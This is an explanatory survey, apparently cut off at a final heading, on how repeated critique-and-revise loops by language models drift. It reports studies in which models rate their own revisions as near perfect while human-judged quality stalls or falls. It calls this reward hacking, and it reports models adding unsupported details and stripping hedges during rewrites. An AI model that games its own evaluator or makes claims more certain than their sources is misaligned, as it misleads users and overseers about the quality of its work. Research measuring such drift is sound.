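# Directional drift in repeated self-refinement by language models

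## What is a critique-and-revise loop, and what is a fluency proxy?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, the prompt. Its first reply is often not its best. A common remedy is to ask a model to criticise the reply, and then to ask for a new version that answers the criticism. A critique-and-revise loop does this for several rounds, feeding each new version back in. The evaluator is the model that criticises or scores the text, and the reviser is the model that rewrites it. One model can fill both roles under two different prompts. The whole procedure fits in four steps:

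1. The model writes a first version, *y*₀, for the task *x*.
2. The evaluator reads *x* and the current version *yₜ* and returns written feedback, usually with a score.
3. The reviser reads *x*, *yₜ* and the feedback, and writes a revision.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the evaluator finds nothing more to fix, the score passes a threshold, or the rounds run out.

Suppose a model has to describe a bridge from three notes. The parish minutes put its opening in 1931, a newspaper puts it in 1932, and a toll keeper once counted 400 carts in a week. (The bridge, the texts and the scores are inventions.) The first draft scores 6 out of 10:

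> The bridge at Tarrow Mill opened in 1931, though one newspaper gives 1932. A toll keeper once counted 400 carts in a week.

The evaluator objects that the opening hedges and that a reader cannot tell why the bridge matters. The first revision scores 8:

> The bridge at Tarrow Mill opened in 1931 and soon became the valley's main road to market, carrying 400 carts a week.

This time the evaluator finds the text clear but the ending flat, and asks for a sense of scale. The second revision scores 9:

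> The bridge at Tarrow Mill transformed the valley when it opened in 1931. More than 400 carts crossed it every week, connecting isolated farms to a thriving market.

Every edit answers the criticism and makes the prose smoother, but the paragraph becomes less faithful to the notes. The first round drops the doubt about the date, turns one week's count into regular traffic, and adds a claim about the main road that no note supports. The second inflates the figure of 400 and adds the isolated farms and the thriving market. Neither critique asked for a falsehood. The example was designed to produce this drift, and an evaluator that required a note behind every number would have pushed the text closer to the notes.

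### Which revisions survive

The four steps don't specify whether a revision replaces the old version. The simplest rule is to accept every revision, whatever its score. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, where one model was both author and judge of college application essays for five rounds.

A score-gated loop keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the version before it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) uses such a loop for translation, constrained writing and mathematics, with the model scoring its own work. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a Google system with a similar gate that writes research papers from notes and experimental logs. The system accepts a revision if a simulated peer review gives it a higher overall score, or the same overall score with no net loss on the sub-scores.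 Otherwise, it restores the previous version and stops.

Other loops produce several revisions and continue from the best one. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to existing machine-learning papers. Its system starts with three revisions, branches again from the best-scoring version, and runs for up to 120 iterations.

| Rule | Next version, where *r* is a revision and *s* the score | Can the score fall? |
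|---|---|---|
| Keep every revision | *r* | Yes |
| Keep a revision only if it scores higher | *r* if *s*(*r*) > *s*(*yₜ*), otherwise *yₜ* | No, provided the evaluator scores the same text the same way twice |
| Keep the best of several | the *rᵢ* with the highest *s*(*rᵢ*) | Only if every revision scores lower and the current version is not a candidate |

A stopping threshold, unlike a gate, does not prevent a revision from scoring lower than the version before it. For example, the automated research system in *ScientistTwo* (2026) keeps revising a manuscript until a reviewer model scores it at least 8 out of 10 or the budget runs out. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents reviewed and revised their own work for up to three rounds, and 23% of Claude Code's revisions to its papers lowered the score.

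The choice of rule determines where change can come from. The selection effect is the part of the change due to which versions the loop keeps, and revision bias is the part due to how the reviser tends to alter any text. A loop that keeps every revision has no selection effect, so its evaluator can change the text only by advising the reviser. A score-gated loop can have both. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes what looks like revision bias in a study of literary translation across nine models. Refinement moved the translations towards the reviser's own way of writing and did little to correct the draft's errors.

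### Where the loops came from and where they run

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used an early and influential version of the loop to make training data in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant at the AI company Anthropic without asking people to label harmful answers. They gave a model prompts that invited harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticised its own reply under a written principle and rewrote it. It made four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, each under one of 16 principles drawn at random. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds.

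Bai and colleagues measured the effect of each round with preference models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Part of that fall is surely intended, since a refusal to help with a break-in is less helpful to the person asking. The researchers also warned that preference models become less reliable at high scores. When they read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious.

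*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned the loop into a general method for improving a reply at the moment of use, without training. A single model drafts, criticises and rewrites for at most four rounds, and its prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback. The method raised results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but the gains varied widely. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies went from 25.4 to 74.6, while its success rate on mathematics problems went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the poor result in mathematics to the critique, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The loop also helped where the measure was not a matter of taste. GPT-4 went from 15% to 45% on a task that required it to fit a list of given concepts into a sentence, which a program can check.

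By 2026 such loops were common engineering practice. The largest category in the survey by Chen and colleagues, with 393 papers, covers systems that improve during use, of which revising outputs is the best-known form. In May 2026 Anthropic offered developers the loop as a feature (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader returns the work for revision until it meets the rubric. The loop runs for three rounds by default and at most 20 (Nowicki and Bhat, *Outcomes*, 2026). Anthropic also recommends the feature for subjective qualities, such as whether copy matches a brand's voice, and the writing tool Spiral uses it to hold back drafts that fall short of its editorial principles. The software company LangChain describes a similar tool in *Grading rubrics*. Automated research also relies on the loop for writing papers, and mathematical agents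 use it to produce proofs (*Turing Agent*, 2026).

### Scores that follow polish

All these systems are guided by a proxy score, a measured score or verdict that stands in for something harder to measure. True quality is the quality people actually want, and a study has to estimate it with a check outside the loop, such as expert ratings, a reference answer or a test. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes *R* for the intended reward and *R̂* for the proxy, and points out that a wrong proxy isn't always harmful. If *R̂* = *R* + *c* for some constant *c*, every score is off by the same amount, but the proxy still ranks all texts correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. A proxy does harm only if it misranks texts that the loop can produce.

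A fluency proxy is a proxy score that rises with readability, polish, confidence or elaboration, whether or not the content is correct. A score can behave this way even if nobody designed it to. Xu and colleagues instructed their evaluator to find translation errors and give the location, type and severity of each, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). In one example, the Yoruba source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11. Two rounds later, the translation still described four rats developing diabetes, but "At this point" had become "Presently" and "he added" had become "he elaborated". GPT-4 now scored it 0, while the human rater still scored it −11. More generally, Xu and colleagues found that the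 loop improved fluency and understandability without necessarily making the improvements the prompt asked for.

One reason is that an evaluator can respond only to what it is given. *Science or Slop?* (2026) tests a loop in which a reviewer must judge a paper's clarity, the soundness of its approach and the strength of its evidence. The reviewer sees only the manuscript's source text, so it may well pass an unsound experiment that is described convincingly. Nowicki and Bhat warn developers of the same weakness. A grader told to check that a brief "covers" a topic can approve it after finding a paragraph on the topic, without opening a source. The grader has to check the sources if it is told to fetch each cited page and search it for the quotation.

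A proxy can also measure fluency indirectly. Zhao and colleagues' APRES system scores papers on a rubric selected for predicting citations, and they cite earlier research in which more readable papers were cited more often. They call the rubric a surrogate, forbid the reviser to change results, and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the reviser introduced no inaccuracies. Readers with training in machine learning preferred the revised paper in 79% of 364 pairs. This is good evidence that the revised papers read better, but weaker evidence that their claims survived intact, because the readers judged which version seemed of higher quality, and human preference can also be a fluency proxy.

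None of this requires changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, because the changes accumulate in the text. Pan and colleagues point out that a loop with frozen weights still optimises a score, as training does, by searching for text that scores higher. Wahi gives an example involving a prompt, which is text that a system reuses. The rewritten prompt adopted vocabulary that a model judge rewarded, and this raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

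### Drift with and without a direction

In everyday speech, drift is slow, unintended movement. In biology, genetic drift is a change in how common a gene variant is, caused by chance differences in which individuals leave offspring, so it has no preferred direction. The word means almost the opposite in the theory of evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that search for good solutions by varying and selecting candidates. Drift there is the expected change in a single step, usually in the remaining distance to a solution, so zero drift means no tendency to move closer or farther away.

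Random drift, as in biology, is accumulated change with no preferred direction. Directional drift is change that, averaged over many texts, goes the same way from round to round. They can't be distinguished from a single text, because a paragraph that loses its hedges over five rounds might have done so by chance. If 100 paragraphs go through the loop and about as many gain hedges as lose them, the average stays about the same, though each paragraph may have changed a lot. If 90 of them lose hedges, the drift is directional. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between random error, which more sampling can reduce, and systematic error, which all the samples share and more sampling doesn't change. Directional drift isn't necessarily bad, since a loop that steadily removed mistakes would also show it.

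The comparison with biology rests on variation, inheritance and selection. Individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring because of how they differ. Together, these conditions can turn small differences into large changes over generations without anyone planning the result. In a critique-and-revise loop, the revisions provide variation, each round inherits the last version kept, and a score gate or a choice among several revisions provides selection. The comparison is inexact in at least one way, because a reviser has read the critique, while mutations do not arise in response to what the organism needs.

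Selection in these loops is mostly local, meaning that the loop chooses among small variations of the current version without looking further ahead. In the bridge example, deleting the thriving market would make the paragraph plainer, but an evaluator that rewards scale would score the revision 8, below the current 9. A score-gated loop would reject it, even if the next round could have put something true and interesting in the market's place.

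### Three ways for score and quality to part

Suppose the evaluator's score for an essay rises from 5 to 9 over several rounds, and experts rate the same versions on the same scale. If the experts' rating rises from 5 to 6, the essay has improved by less than the score indicates, but a user who abandoned the loop would still lose a real improvement. If their rating stays at 5, the user has paid for extra rounds that didn't improve the essay and has gained unwarranted confidence in it. If it falls to 4, the user should have kept the first draft.

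Writers on the subject often do not distinguish between these outcomes. Pan and colleagues call a rising score reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of a flawed measure of success, whether quality stagnates or declines. Wahi treats a rising proxy with falling quality as the characteristic sign of over-optimisation, but allows that an exploit can leave quality unchanged. The weakest outcome, in which quality rises less than the score, is the hardest to establish because both must be measured on the same scale. Pan and colleagues gave the same ten-point rubric to the model and their 23 human annotators, and Xu and colleagues mapped an automatic translation metric onto the range of the human scores. Showing that quality stayed flat or fell does not require a common scale, but it does require ratings from the rounds in between. If quality rose for two rounds and then fell back to where it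 started, it would look flat in a comparison of only the first and last versions.

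## Do scores rise while quality stalls or falls?

To answer this question, an experiment has to score the same texts twice, once with the loop's own evaluator and once with a check outside the loop. Few experiments do this, and two that did, Xu et al. (2024) and Pan et al. (2024), used models that are now several generations old. Most later studies track quality from round to round but leave out the loop's own score, so they can show that quality stalled but not that the score kept rising.

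### Better scores for the same translations

Xu and colleagues ran their score-gated loop for ten rounds with six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The main task was to translate 400 sentences into English, 100 each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The researchers avoided languages such as Chinese because GPT-4 already translated them almost as well as people, leaving little to improve. The models also attempted 100 writing tasks, each requiring a text that included about 30 given words, and 100 mathematics problems.

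Their main statistic is the bias in a model's scores for its own work. If θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for text *i* and θᵢ is the text's true quality on the same scale, then over *n* texts

Bias = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

where E[θ̂ᵢ] is the score the model would give text *i* on average. A positive bias means that the model overrates itself. On the translation scale a major error costs 5 points and a minor one costs 1, so a bias of 10 is like missing two major errors in every sentence.

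The bias grew with each revision of the Yoruba sentence about the formerly diabetic mice. GPT-4 and the human rater both scored the first translation −11, so the bias was 0. The first revision called the animals "healthy" instead of "without diabetes" and changed "he added" to "he clarified". GPT-4 raised its score to −10 while the rater's fell to −12, for a bias of 2. After the second revision, GPT-4 listed no errors and the rater's score returned to −11, for a bias of 11. Both revisions kept the original mistranslation, and both passed the gate, even though the rater scored the first revision lower than the translation it replaced.

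To check the scores on a larger sample, one graduate student marked the errors in Yoruba translations by three of the models, with access to the reference translation. For each model, the student marked 50 first drafts and 50 versions from round 10.

| Model | Its own score, round 0 to 10 | Human score, round 0 to 10 | Reported bias, round 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 to −0.52 | −15.0 to −15.1 | 8.06 to 14.6 |
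| Gemini | −8.92 to −0.72 | −17.3 to −18.3 | 9.62 to 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.61 to −0.03 | −22.2 to −21.9 | 19.6 to 21.9 |

GPT-4's bias grew by about 6.5 points, almost entirely because its own score rose. By round 10 it rated its translations almost perfect, while the human score had moved by a tenth of a point. The human score for Gemini's translations fell by one point, equivalent to one minor error per sentence. With 50 sentences and one annotator, that drop is too small to establish a decline. (Gemini's averages imply a starting bias of about 8.4, not the 9.62 that Xu and colleagues report, which would make the growth in its bias slightly larger.) GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias grew least, but only because the model rated its poor first drafts so highly that its score had almost no room to rise.

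In translation, then, scores rose while quality stayed flat. The obvious weakness is the single annotator, since we can't tell how far a second one would have agreed. But Xu and colleagues also used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, and it showed no improvement for GPT-4 or Gemini over ten rounds either. They converted BLEURT's scores to the human scale using 28,125 other translations that had both kinds of score. The conversion affects the size of the gap in points, but it could hardly hide a real improvement.

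Fluency and understandability improved for all three models, at least according to UniEval, a model trained to rate several qualities of a text separately. No person rated fluency in this experiment.

Results were better on the writing task, where GPT-3.5-Turbo used all the required words in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its texts by the fifth round. The model's own estimate of its success rose much faster, and for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 the real gains levelled off after round 5. The self-estimates overstated the improvement, but it was real, and a user who skipped self-refinement would have missed it. For mathematics, Xu and colleagues report only that the bias grew, so accuracy may have risen slowly, stayed the same or fallen.

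Some of the rise in these scores is automatic, since the gate rejects any revision that scores lower. Xu and colleagues tested selection without revision by having three of the models produce between 1 and 32 translations of each sentence and pick the one they scored highest. From 1 translation to 32, bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral, and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE. A larger pool is more likely to contain a translation that the model overrates. Selection can therefore widen the gap without revision bias, although a larger bias doesn't show that the chosen translation was worse than a random one.

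### Essays and the evaluator's memory

Pan and colleagues' loop had no gate, so selection cannot explain its results. They used 23 college application essays collected in 2019, before students could have had much help from language models. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 filled both roles. The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and included an overall score out of 10.

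The human evaluation in this study is much stronger than in the translation experiment. Pan and colleagues hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three of them graded each version, and no annotator graded more than one version from the same run of the loop.

With GPT-3.5, the model and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The model's scores then climbed well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores stayed flat until they dropped in the last round. GPT-4 also scored the essays too high in the middle rounds, but the essays did improve, and the human scores were rising by the end. The drop with GPT-3.5 was seen only in the last of five rounds and on 23 essays, so a longer run would be needed to confirm it.

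For GPT-3.5, the human and model scores both kept rising on only one rubric item, conventions. Grammar and punctuation have fairly fixed rules, and a model that has learned the rules can apply and check them. On every other item, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

A sample run published by Pan and colleagues suggests what the evaluator was rewarding. In the original essay, a student describes a rainy morning when most of a choral speaking team failed to turn up for practice. The first revision mostly reworded the essay, replacing "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", and the score for details rose from 5 to 8. The second revision added a moral about trust and leadership after the student's joking last line, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the third round, the author model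 returned the essay unchanged, and the evaluator cut its score for details from 9 to 7.

The evaluator's scores depended heavily on whether it had the earlier drafts and feedback. When Pan and colleagues had the same model rescore every essay with the same rubric but without that history, the scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could evidently grade a single essay about as people did, but its scores became inflated when it graded as a participant in the exchange.

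The researchers then gave each role either one or three earlier rounds as context. This made four combinations for each of the 23 essays, or 92 runs per model. For GPT-3.5, the scores diverged clearly from human judgement when author and evaluator had the same number of rounds, and more so when both had three. When one had three and the other had one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text in the prompt cannot explain this, because the gap was clear when both roles had one round but not significant when one of them had three. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. With so few essays, though, the test may have missed a real gap in the unequal runs.

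Shared history can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' models never saw the full history. Their evaluator received the source sentence and the current translation, yet its scores rose to nearly perfect, while the similarly memoryless essay scorer stayed close to human judgement. One possible reason is that the translation loop, unlike the essay experiment, had a gate, which preserves any score that comes out too high by luck. Another is that the models understood Yoruba too poorly to recognise a mistranslation, whereas they could read the essays well. Neither study tested these possibilities.

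### Newer systems: fuller reports, similar accuracy

Loops built since then often search for new evidence between rounds, which should give them a better chance of correcting mistakes. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that diagnoses faults in telecom equipment at Nokia. It gathers evidence from old support tickets, system logs and technical documents, then writes a report on the cause and the fix. An evaluator scores the report out of 5 on each of five criteria, such as whether the fix is specific. If any score is 3 or less, the loop searches further and revises the report.

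This evaluator has no access to the engineers' eventual diagnosis. For the study, a separate model scored each version against that diagnosis and used the engineers' debugging notes to judge technical depth. Of 987 tickets, 674 went through all five rounds (a first report and four revisions). On a scale from 0 to 5, completeness rose from 4.26 to 4.36, while accuracy slipped from 2.72 to 2.63. Technical depth fell from 4.36 to 3.83, with almost all of the drop in the first revision. According to Javaji and colleagues, the evaluator's requests for wider coverage led the model to replace error codes and parameter values with general explanations.

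The decline in accuracy is statistically significant but small. 59% of the reports kept the same accuracy score, while 25% lost accuracy and 16% gained it. The fall in technical depth is harder to dismiss, since 47% of the reports lost depth and only about 11% gained any. However, the outside scorer was a model, and Javaji and colleagues have not yet compared its scores with engineers' ratings. The sample also probably leans towards harder cases, because a ticket reached the last round only if the evaluator had found fault with all four earlier versions. For the same reason, the study doesn't show that revising the reports led the evaluator to accept them. The nearest thing to a rising proxy score is completeness, which the evaluator does check for, and it rose by only a tenth of a point.

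*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports rising scores but no outside measure of quality. The study simulated academic peer review with one model as reviewer and another as reviser. Papers that averaged below 6 out of 10 went back for revision and a new review. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by a model and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers written by people. After a second revision, the reviewer had accepted every model-written paper.

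Part of this rise may come from choosing papers for their low scores. If review scores vary by chance, these papers will tend to score higher in a second review even if nobody changes a word. Human annotators did find some real improvement in the model-written papers. They excluded 56 of the reviewer's criticisms because no rewriting could have fixed them, and judged that the revisions had improved on 81 of the other 174.

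The study could not test whether revision made the papers more or less accurate. To save time, the system that wrote them predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, so there were no real findings to report. The study therefore shows a rising score and some better passages, but doesn't establish which of the three outcomes occurred. In a more informative side experiment, Li and colleagues had a model reword human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. Rewording 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. Clearer wording improves a paper, but the research described was the same.

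Scores can also rise without an improvement in quality when they are used to train a model rather than to guide revisions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the share of a model's mathematics answers that a model judge passed rose from about 65% to over 80% in three of five training runs, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%.

The largest human evaluation is more favourable to the loop. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied literary translation with nine models, and professional translators assessed more than a million words by four of them. In one procedure, the model lists the errors in its translation and then revises it, a critique-and-revise loop without a score gate. The table shows how the human scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed from the first translation. The overall score is not an average of the other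 columns.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +3.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +5.0 |

All four models' translations improved on Tan and colleagues' overall score, but accuracy fell slightly for three of them. It rose only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were by far the least accurate. Whether quality stalled therefore depends on what the reader wanted. A publisher of novels may well want style to count as much as it does in the overall score, but someone translating a contract would have gained little or nothing from refinement by the other three models.

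Even the small losses in accuracy are uncertain. In a separate test, translators compared passages translated by DeepSeek-V3 before and after four rounds of revision. This time the model was simply asked for a better translation, without a critique. The translators judged the revised passage more accurate in 50% of cases and the original in 16%, and saw no difference in the rest. Nearly all of the advantage came from Spanish, where the revision won 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties. In German it won 14 of 27, which is close to chance. Tan and colleagues measured quality but didn't track a score inside the loop, so their results don't show whether the models would have overrated it.

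### How good is the evidence for a fall?

The evidence that quality stalls is stronger than the evidence that it falls. Accuracy stayed roughly level in Xu and colleagues' translations, in the Nokia reports and in three of the four models that the professional translators assessed. Outright declines are rarer, and each has a complication.

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a statistical analysis of the yields of 28 Japanese rice fields and asked it for recommendations to farmers. The model revised its advice ten times, writing code for further analyses and charts before each revision. Twelve crop scientists then rated all 11 versions in random order on seven criteria, with a top mark of 7.

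The crop scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three revisions, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The early revisions substantially improved the advice. The first version told farmers to keep "shallow flooding during hot periods", while the third revision gave water depths in centimetres and the temperatures at which to act. Later versions became longer and more abstract, and included more and more about costs, although the data contained no economic information. The scientists' marks for attention to costs still rose and stayed high to the end, perhaps because the criterion covered only whether the advice addressed costs, not whether the figures had any basis.

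Fourteen language models rated the same versions. Their average rating also rose and then fell, from 4.78 at the start to 6.21 after four revisions and 5.18 after ten. Comparing only the first and last versions would suggest that the loop had helped, judging by the models' ratings, but that it had done harm, judging by those of the crop scientists, whose last rating was well below their first.

However, all 11 versions come from a single run. Ratings from twelve raters give a good estimate of the quality of those texts, but they can't show whether a second run would have gone the same way, and so whether the drift was directional or random. The loop also ran for ten rounds without a score, so the model ratings had no effect on the revisions.

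*Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over 16 runs, declined gradually as the model kept refining its answers. Accuracy rose steadily when the model instead solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer. The paper presents GPT-OSS-20B as one of the models that suffer most from errors in earlier drafts, so the result is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The paper also doesn't track any score from the refinement loop.

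*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether quality falls. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into web-page code, then criticised and rewrote the result seven times. A program compared each version with a reference on a scale from 0 to 1, so this measure of quality did not depend on raters' taste. For 476 tables from company reports, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 42% of the tables getting worse and 24% getting better. For 272 tables from a wider range of documents, the average barely changed, although 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better.

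Kim also found that the evaluator's scores were poor at picking out the better versions. When two versions of a company table differed, the evaluator gave them the same score about half the time. Choosing the highest-scoring version of each company table gave worse results on average than keeping the first draft. Kim then simulated a rule that accepted a revision only if it outscored the current version by a set margin. No margin improved the company tables. On the other set, a margin of 20 points out of 100 raised the average by about 0.012, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

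Part of the fall in the company tables reflects the reference's conventions. In a typical error, a section label started in an ordinary cell, as in the reference. The evaluator flagged this as obscuring the table's structure, and the model turned the label into a full-width heading. Some readers might prefer the heading, but no person rated the tables. The loss was also hard to reproduce. In a smaller experiment, asking the model to improve its tables without restrictions lowered the average by 0.012, but two later reruns gave changes of 0.0000 and +0.0007. Kim suspects that the requests may have reached different servers, but couldn't confirm it.

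When Kim tried five other models on 100 tables, even the direction of the change varied. A model with poor first drafts gained about 0.09 from the loop, and one with good first drafts lost about 0.06. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches the literary translations, where only the model that started with the lowest accuracy improved in accuracy.

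## Does text drift when nothing scores it?

Even in a loop without a gate, such as Pan and colleagues' essay loop, the reviser uses the evaluator's criticism to decide what to change. An experiment has to remove the evaluator too to show what a reviser does by itself. In such an experiment, the model receives a text and a fixed instruction, such as to paraphrase it, and then repeatedly rewrites its own output. Psychologists have long run such chains with people, much like the children's game of telephone.

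Without a score there is no selection effect, so any consistent direction of change across many texts must come from revision bias. The instruction itself can cause such a change, since a request for shorter text will produce shorter text. The most informative experiments therefore ask for rewrites that should not change the measured property.

### What a single edit changes

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and plotted the results on two axes. The students'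 revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, all in much the same direction, into a region that contained no student essays.

A two-axis plot leaves out most of the information in an embedding, but simple word counts are consistent with it. When the models revised freely, adjectives became 57% to 90% more common and pronouns 40% to 60% less common, while the students typically changed the frequency of each class of word by less than 5%. Asking for minimal edits made surprisingly little difference, and adjectives still became 40% to 87% more common.

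One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This made the conclusion firmer, but it no longer followed from the reason given.

The expert's comments can't account for the shift, because the students worked from the same comments and the models changed the essays more without any. The shift isn't simply towards stronger opinions, because prose can evidently sound more assured while committing its author to less. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among people who relied heavily on a model than among people who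 had none. The heavy users chose to rely on it, so part of the difference may come from the people rather than the model.

### Certainty after one rewrite and after five

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured assurance directly and followed it through repeated rewrites. They call a change in how certain a text sounds, during a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning, certainty distortion. If *c*(*x*) is the certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1, the change from the original *x*ₒ to the model's version *x*ₘ is

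δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

The distortion rate is the share of texts with a nonzero δ, and it splits into a share that rose and a share that fell. For example, one radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase by Qwen3 8B gave it as the explanation.

The researchers showed both versions, unlabelled, to GPT-5.4 mini and asked which one stated the main finding with more certainty, instead of scoring each text separately. They asked twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory answers as a tie.

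To check this judge, they also collected judgements of 240 pairs from 129 people. The people often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model's rankings correlated with the human average at 0.47, while a typical person's correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. The judge is at least as good as one ordinary reader, so it is usable for averages over hundreds of sentences but unreliable for any single sentence.

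The texts were 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and of 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the medical ones, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

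A cautious sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so a sample full of cautious sentences could become more certain on average even if the rewrites changed certainty at random. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of cautious and confident originals. In the medical set, the models made 25% to 30% of the cautious sentences more certain, but all except Llama made fewer than 16% of the confident ones less certain, so the originals' starting certainty explains part of the pattern but not this imbalance.

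The researchers also tested larger models on the task with the most distortion in each set. For science, that task was rewriting a finding as if for *The New York Times*. They report the total rate and the share that rose, so the share that fell is the difference between the two.

| Model | News rewrite: rose / fell | Medical paraphrase: rose / fell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% / 21.1% | 20.8% / 5.0% |
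| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% / 24.4% | 9.8% / 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% / 31.0% | 16.2% / 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% / 25.2% | 19.9% / 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% / 26.7% | 11.4% / 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% / 24.0% | 17.4% / 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% / 26.7% | 14.8% / 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% / 19.6% | 15.5% / 3.1% |

Language models usually make text more certain, but the table shows that they don't always. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of the news items twice as often as it raised it, and did the reverse with the medical sentences. The direction of drift therefore depends on both the model and the task.

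Each model paraphrased its own output five times without feedback from an evaluator, and the judge compared every version with the original. In the scientific set, most of the change came with the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off. In the medical set, the text kept drifting toward greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty stayed flat, at under 15% for four of the five models.

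The doubling shows that more sentences ended up more certain than they started, not that each sentence became more certain with every round. The two sets may differ because the medical sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty, 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54. A sentence with a single "may" can lose it only once. Nobody has tested people on the same chain of rewrites, so it isn't known whether they would do better.

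Belem and colleagues consider three causes. The first is that a model strengthens claims it already takes to be true. They tested this by asking the models about each scientific claim, and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between a model's answer and how it changed the sentence.

The changes in certainty don't seem to come only from models absorbing the conventions of science journalism, which tends to drop hedges. When the same judge compared the findings with news stories that people had written about them, it found changed certainty in 23.9%, against 44% to 75% for the models' versions. Models also distorted certainty in plain paraphrasing, which has no journalistic convention to follow.

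The remaining possible cause is post-training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Earlier research on question answering found that emphatic wording became more common after this stage, and that the models used to score answers penalised expressions of doubt. Nobody has shown the same for paraphrasing. If it holds there too, revision bias and selection are harder to separate, because a fluency proxy applied during training would later bias the model's revisions even with no evaluator present. Telling the models to preserve the text's level of certainty roughly balanced the rises and falls, so instructions can at least partly counter the bias.

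### One direction, or one destination?

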